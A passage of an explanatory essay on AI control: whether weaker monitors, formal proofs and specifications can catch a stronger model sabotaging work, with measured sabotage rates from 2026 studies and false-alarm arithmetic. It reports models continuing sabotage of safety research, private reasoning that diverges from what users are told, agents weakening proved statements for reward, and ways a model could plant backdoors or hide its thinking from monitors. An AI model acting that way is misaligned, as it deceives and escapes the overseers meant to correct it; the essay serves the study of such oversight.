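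The proofs came to about 180 million lines, the Russian news site OpenNET (2026) reports, and Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs along the way, including some that years of fuzzing had missed.

For this kind of flaw, a rare trigger like those of LAVA's bugs no longer helps the planter, because a proof covers every input within its limits. If even one of those inputs makes the program corrupt its memory, the claim that none does is false, and a sound kernel will reject any attempted proof of it.

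But a program containing the two lines that someone added to Linux in 2003 could still meet a guarantee that it never crashes, and so could programs containing most of the Rice students' flaws. EconoTimes notes that the guarantees don't rule out other bugs. The guarantees also apply only to a model of a single-threaded program on one type of processor. OpenNET lists threading problems, links to other software and misbehaving hardware among the remaining risks.

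A developer can prove more than the absence of crashes by writing a fuller specification of what the program should do. In November 2026, Google researchers did this for the encryption software behind the Signal messaging app. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) report that their AI agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof that an eavesdropper can't read messages or impersonate users in certain ways. To rely on the proofs, people have to trust about 26,000 lines that describe the security properties and how the processor behaves.

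At the pace of the Rice students, one person could read those 26,000 lines in about 130 hours. The proof would take 16 working years. The lines are probably harder to understand than the code of a simple voting machine, so 130 hours is optimistic, but a developer could spend several times as many hours on software that so many people rely on.

### What the specification leaves out

A planter who can't get a false proof past the kernel might instead try to influence what the proof is about. In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, explain that a correct proof can fail to show what people want, either because the formal description of the program doesn't match the real program or because the specification doesn't say what people intended. They add that an AI agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement being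 proved.

They illustrate this with an arithmetic mistake from another study. If 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) is 45, but the researchers gave an AI system the false claim that it is 51. The system translated the claim into formal language and specified that *x* is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, and anything can be validly proved from a false premise, so the kernel would accept a proof that the answer is 51.

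No one planted that error, and similar ones are common. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which 89.5% of an AI agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics were valid formal statements, but only 60.5% had the right meaning. Another study tested formal descriptions of real systems written by leading models. Nearly all used the formal language correctly, but on average they matched only about 46% of what the code did. AI judges reviewing a third set of specifications missed a quarter of the faulty ones. A weaker model that reads specifications would do much the same job as those judges.

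People make such mistakes too. Cryspen sells formally verified cryptography, but its specification for a new encryption standard calculated something different from the published standard, according to Symbolic Software (2026), a critic of the company. The error had gone unnoticed since August 2024 because the part of the proof that should have linked the program to the specification was assumed and never completed. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), Cryspen's chief scientist writes that he has learned to be precise about what verified code guarantees.

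The checking software can contain bugs as well. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), Ilunga describes a bug that made Lean, a widely used proof checker, appear to accept an absurdly short proof of the theorem. The bug was outside the kernel, and Lean's developers have fixed it. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes describes running a fuzzer on a verified compression program and finding a memory error in Lean's runtime, which the proof hadn't covered.

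Bugs in a proof checker are less worrying than a weak specification because many people use the same checker. Once someone finds a bug, a single repair protects them all, and reviewers can recheck old proofs. A specification usually belongs to one program, and only one or two people may read the part that contains a mistake.

With a proof, the monitor therefore has to check a much shorter specification for omissions instead of searching a long program for one hidden flaw. This is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, since the statement fits on one line and hasn't changed for centuries. It could take weeks for a payment system, and nobody knows how to write a specification for "help us design a safer AI model".

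### Secrets, knowledge and time

Most of what an AI agent does is too varied to check against a reference or prove correct, so the monitor has to read it and judge. Its chances of finding a hidden flaw then depend on what the monitor and the agent each know and what resources each has.

The undetectability theorems show how much a planter gains from a secret key that the reviewer lacks. To gain this advantage by itself, an AI model would have to keep a key where its developer couldn't find it. A human saboteur can do this easily, but an AI model runs on computers that the developer controls. The developer can record everything the model reads and writes, including its private reasoning, and keep it from storing notes between tasks. Someone who tampered with the training could have put a secret in the model's weights, and a monitor with different weights wouldn't have it. But the developer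 still has the weights and the training record, and can question copies of the model as often as it likes.

A stronger model's secret is more likely to be knowledge that its reviewer lacks. Leike mentions that a malicious AI system could plant a backdoor in another model by controlling only the randomness during training. A reviewer who didn't know this was possible would approve the code. If the developer always supplies the random numbers, the reviewer doesn't need to know about the attack and only has to check that the agent used those numbers. NIST could have removed the danger from Dual EC in a similar way. Such rules have to exist before the work starts, and someone has to realise that the choice is dangerous, but that person doesn't have to be at every review.

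The developer can tell a monitor to expect sabotage, a warning the Linux maintainers did not have. The developer can also have the monitor review each piece of work in a new session, so that it has no memory of earlier reviews. A person who has just read 1,000 clean changes may become reluctant to flag the next one.

The agent's reasoning may be the most valuable information a monitor can have. METR's monitors caught GPT-5 much more often when they could read its reasoning. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues examined cases where Anthropic's Mythos Preview continued sabotage that was already under way. In most of them, the model's private reasoning didn't match what it told the user. A monitor that saw only the final answers could have believed them. Monitors would lose this advantage if models learned to leave such thoughts out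 of their reasoning or to think without writing anything down.

The monitor probably has the advantage in time and money. Weaker models are usually cheaper to run, so a developer can have several of them read the same work, though more readings add little if the models all miss the same flaws, as happened with the repeated audits in AuditBench. Waiting may help more, because a developer that stores complete records can have next year's models review this year's work, just as better microscopes can reveal flaws in an old chip. A later review can't prevent immediate harm, so the developer may want to delay the most consequential actions until a slower review is complete.

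### How often models attempt sabotage

The burden of false alarms depends on how many there are for each sabotage attempt caught, and therefore on how often models make such attempts. Two groups published measurements in 2026.

Kirk and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, had four Claude models act as research agents in an AI company and gave them opportunities to undermine safety research. None did so unprompted. The researchers then placed the models partway through tasks in which sabotage of the research had already begun. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 Preview in none. Opus 4.7 Preview was notably likely to say without prompting that it might be in a test, so its zero is hard to interpret.

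*Gram*, a Google DeepMind study (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026), tested Gemini models in 17 simulated jobs that gave them a reason to commit sabotage. The models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of runs. In many of these cases, the model seemed to be playing a role or pursuing its goal too eagerly. When the researchers made the situations more realistic and removed hints that encouraged misbehaviour, the rate usually fell close to zero.

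A low rate is good news, but it makes the monitor's flags much less reliable. In METR's tests, monitors that saw only GPT-5's actions and outputs caught it in 52% of runs and flagged 5% of innocent ones. The table shows what would happen in 100,000 runs if those figures held.

| Runs with sabotage | Number in 100,000 | Caught | Innocent runs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
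| 2.5%, as in the simulated jobs | 2,500 | 1,300 | 4,875 | 21% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 52 | 4,995 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 5 | 5,000 | 0.1% |

Checking flags takes almost as much work when sabotage is rarer. At ten minutes per flag, reviewing the flags in the last row would take more than 800 hours and confirm about five cases. People also miss a larger share of real targets when targets are rare, so a reviewer might dismiss a real case after hundreds of false alarms.

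How much this matters depends on what happens after a flag. If the developer only discards the work and asks for it again, a false alarm wastes a little computing time, so the monitor can be set to flag work on weak evidence. Few human organisations can do the same, since they can't treat one employee in 20 as a suspect every day. If each flag stops a project or leads to an expensive investigation, the developer will soon insist on stronger evidence before the monitor flags anything, and the monitor will then catch fewer flaws.

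Even when sabotage is rare, one confirmed case is a reason to investigate every copy of a model, because all copies share the same weights. The Linux developers similarly rechecked the university's earlier changes. In the last row of the table, the monitor has only about a one in 1,500 chance of missing all ten sabotaged runs if its chances of catching each one are independent. That chance is much higher if the runs resemble one another. About five sabotaged runs would still succeed before or alongside the ones it caught.

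None of these rates is a fixed property of a model. In AISI's July 2026 hacking tests, models acted against real targets in about 8% of runs. A result of zero doesn't prove much by itself either. A model that sabotages 0.3% of its runs has about a 5% chance of completing a 1,000-run test without an incident, and it would then sabotage around 300 of the next 100,000 runs.

### Reasons for pessimism and for optimism

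A pessimist can point out that developers use stronger models for work that weaker ones can't do, so the monitor is likely to understand the most important work least. If the monitor flags everything it doesn't understand, the stronger model becomes useless, but if it lets some of that work through, the stronger model can hide flaws there. The published detection rates may also be too high, because a model with a real reason to hide might be much more careful than METR's agents were.

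Pessimists also argue that a stronger model could help build the system meant to catch it. AI models already write specifications and proofs, and they will probably write more of the software that runs the monitors. Similarly, the person who planted the XZ Utils backdoor had become one of the project's maintainers. A single flaw in a monitor could outweigh thousands of successful reviews, because it would affect every review that followed.

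Optimists can reply that no human saboteur has ever worked under conditions as unfavourable as an AI model's. A developer can read the model's reasoning, replay the same situation many times, and test what the model does when it appears to be unobserved. The developer also chooses the tasks and tools, and can reject any work that isn't easy to check. Leike adds that a research model doesn't need internet access, a long memory or contact with many people. He also thinks the first such models need only be trustworthy enough to help with the next round of safety research, as long as people discard whatever they can't evaluate.

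The optimists have the better argument for software with a clear purpose, because comparison, proof and strict rules can make the monitor's lack of skill almost irrelevant. AI has also made proofs much easier to produce. The pessimists have the better argument for open-ended work, because nobody has shown that a weaker model can recognise a subtly misleading research result from a stronger one that is trying to mislead it. Leike's plan depends on this kind of work. He accepts that research by AI systems into how to build their successors needs closer scrutiny than most, since a system that wanted power over people could try to get it through that research.
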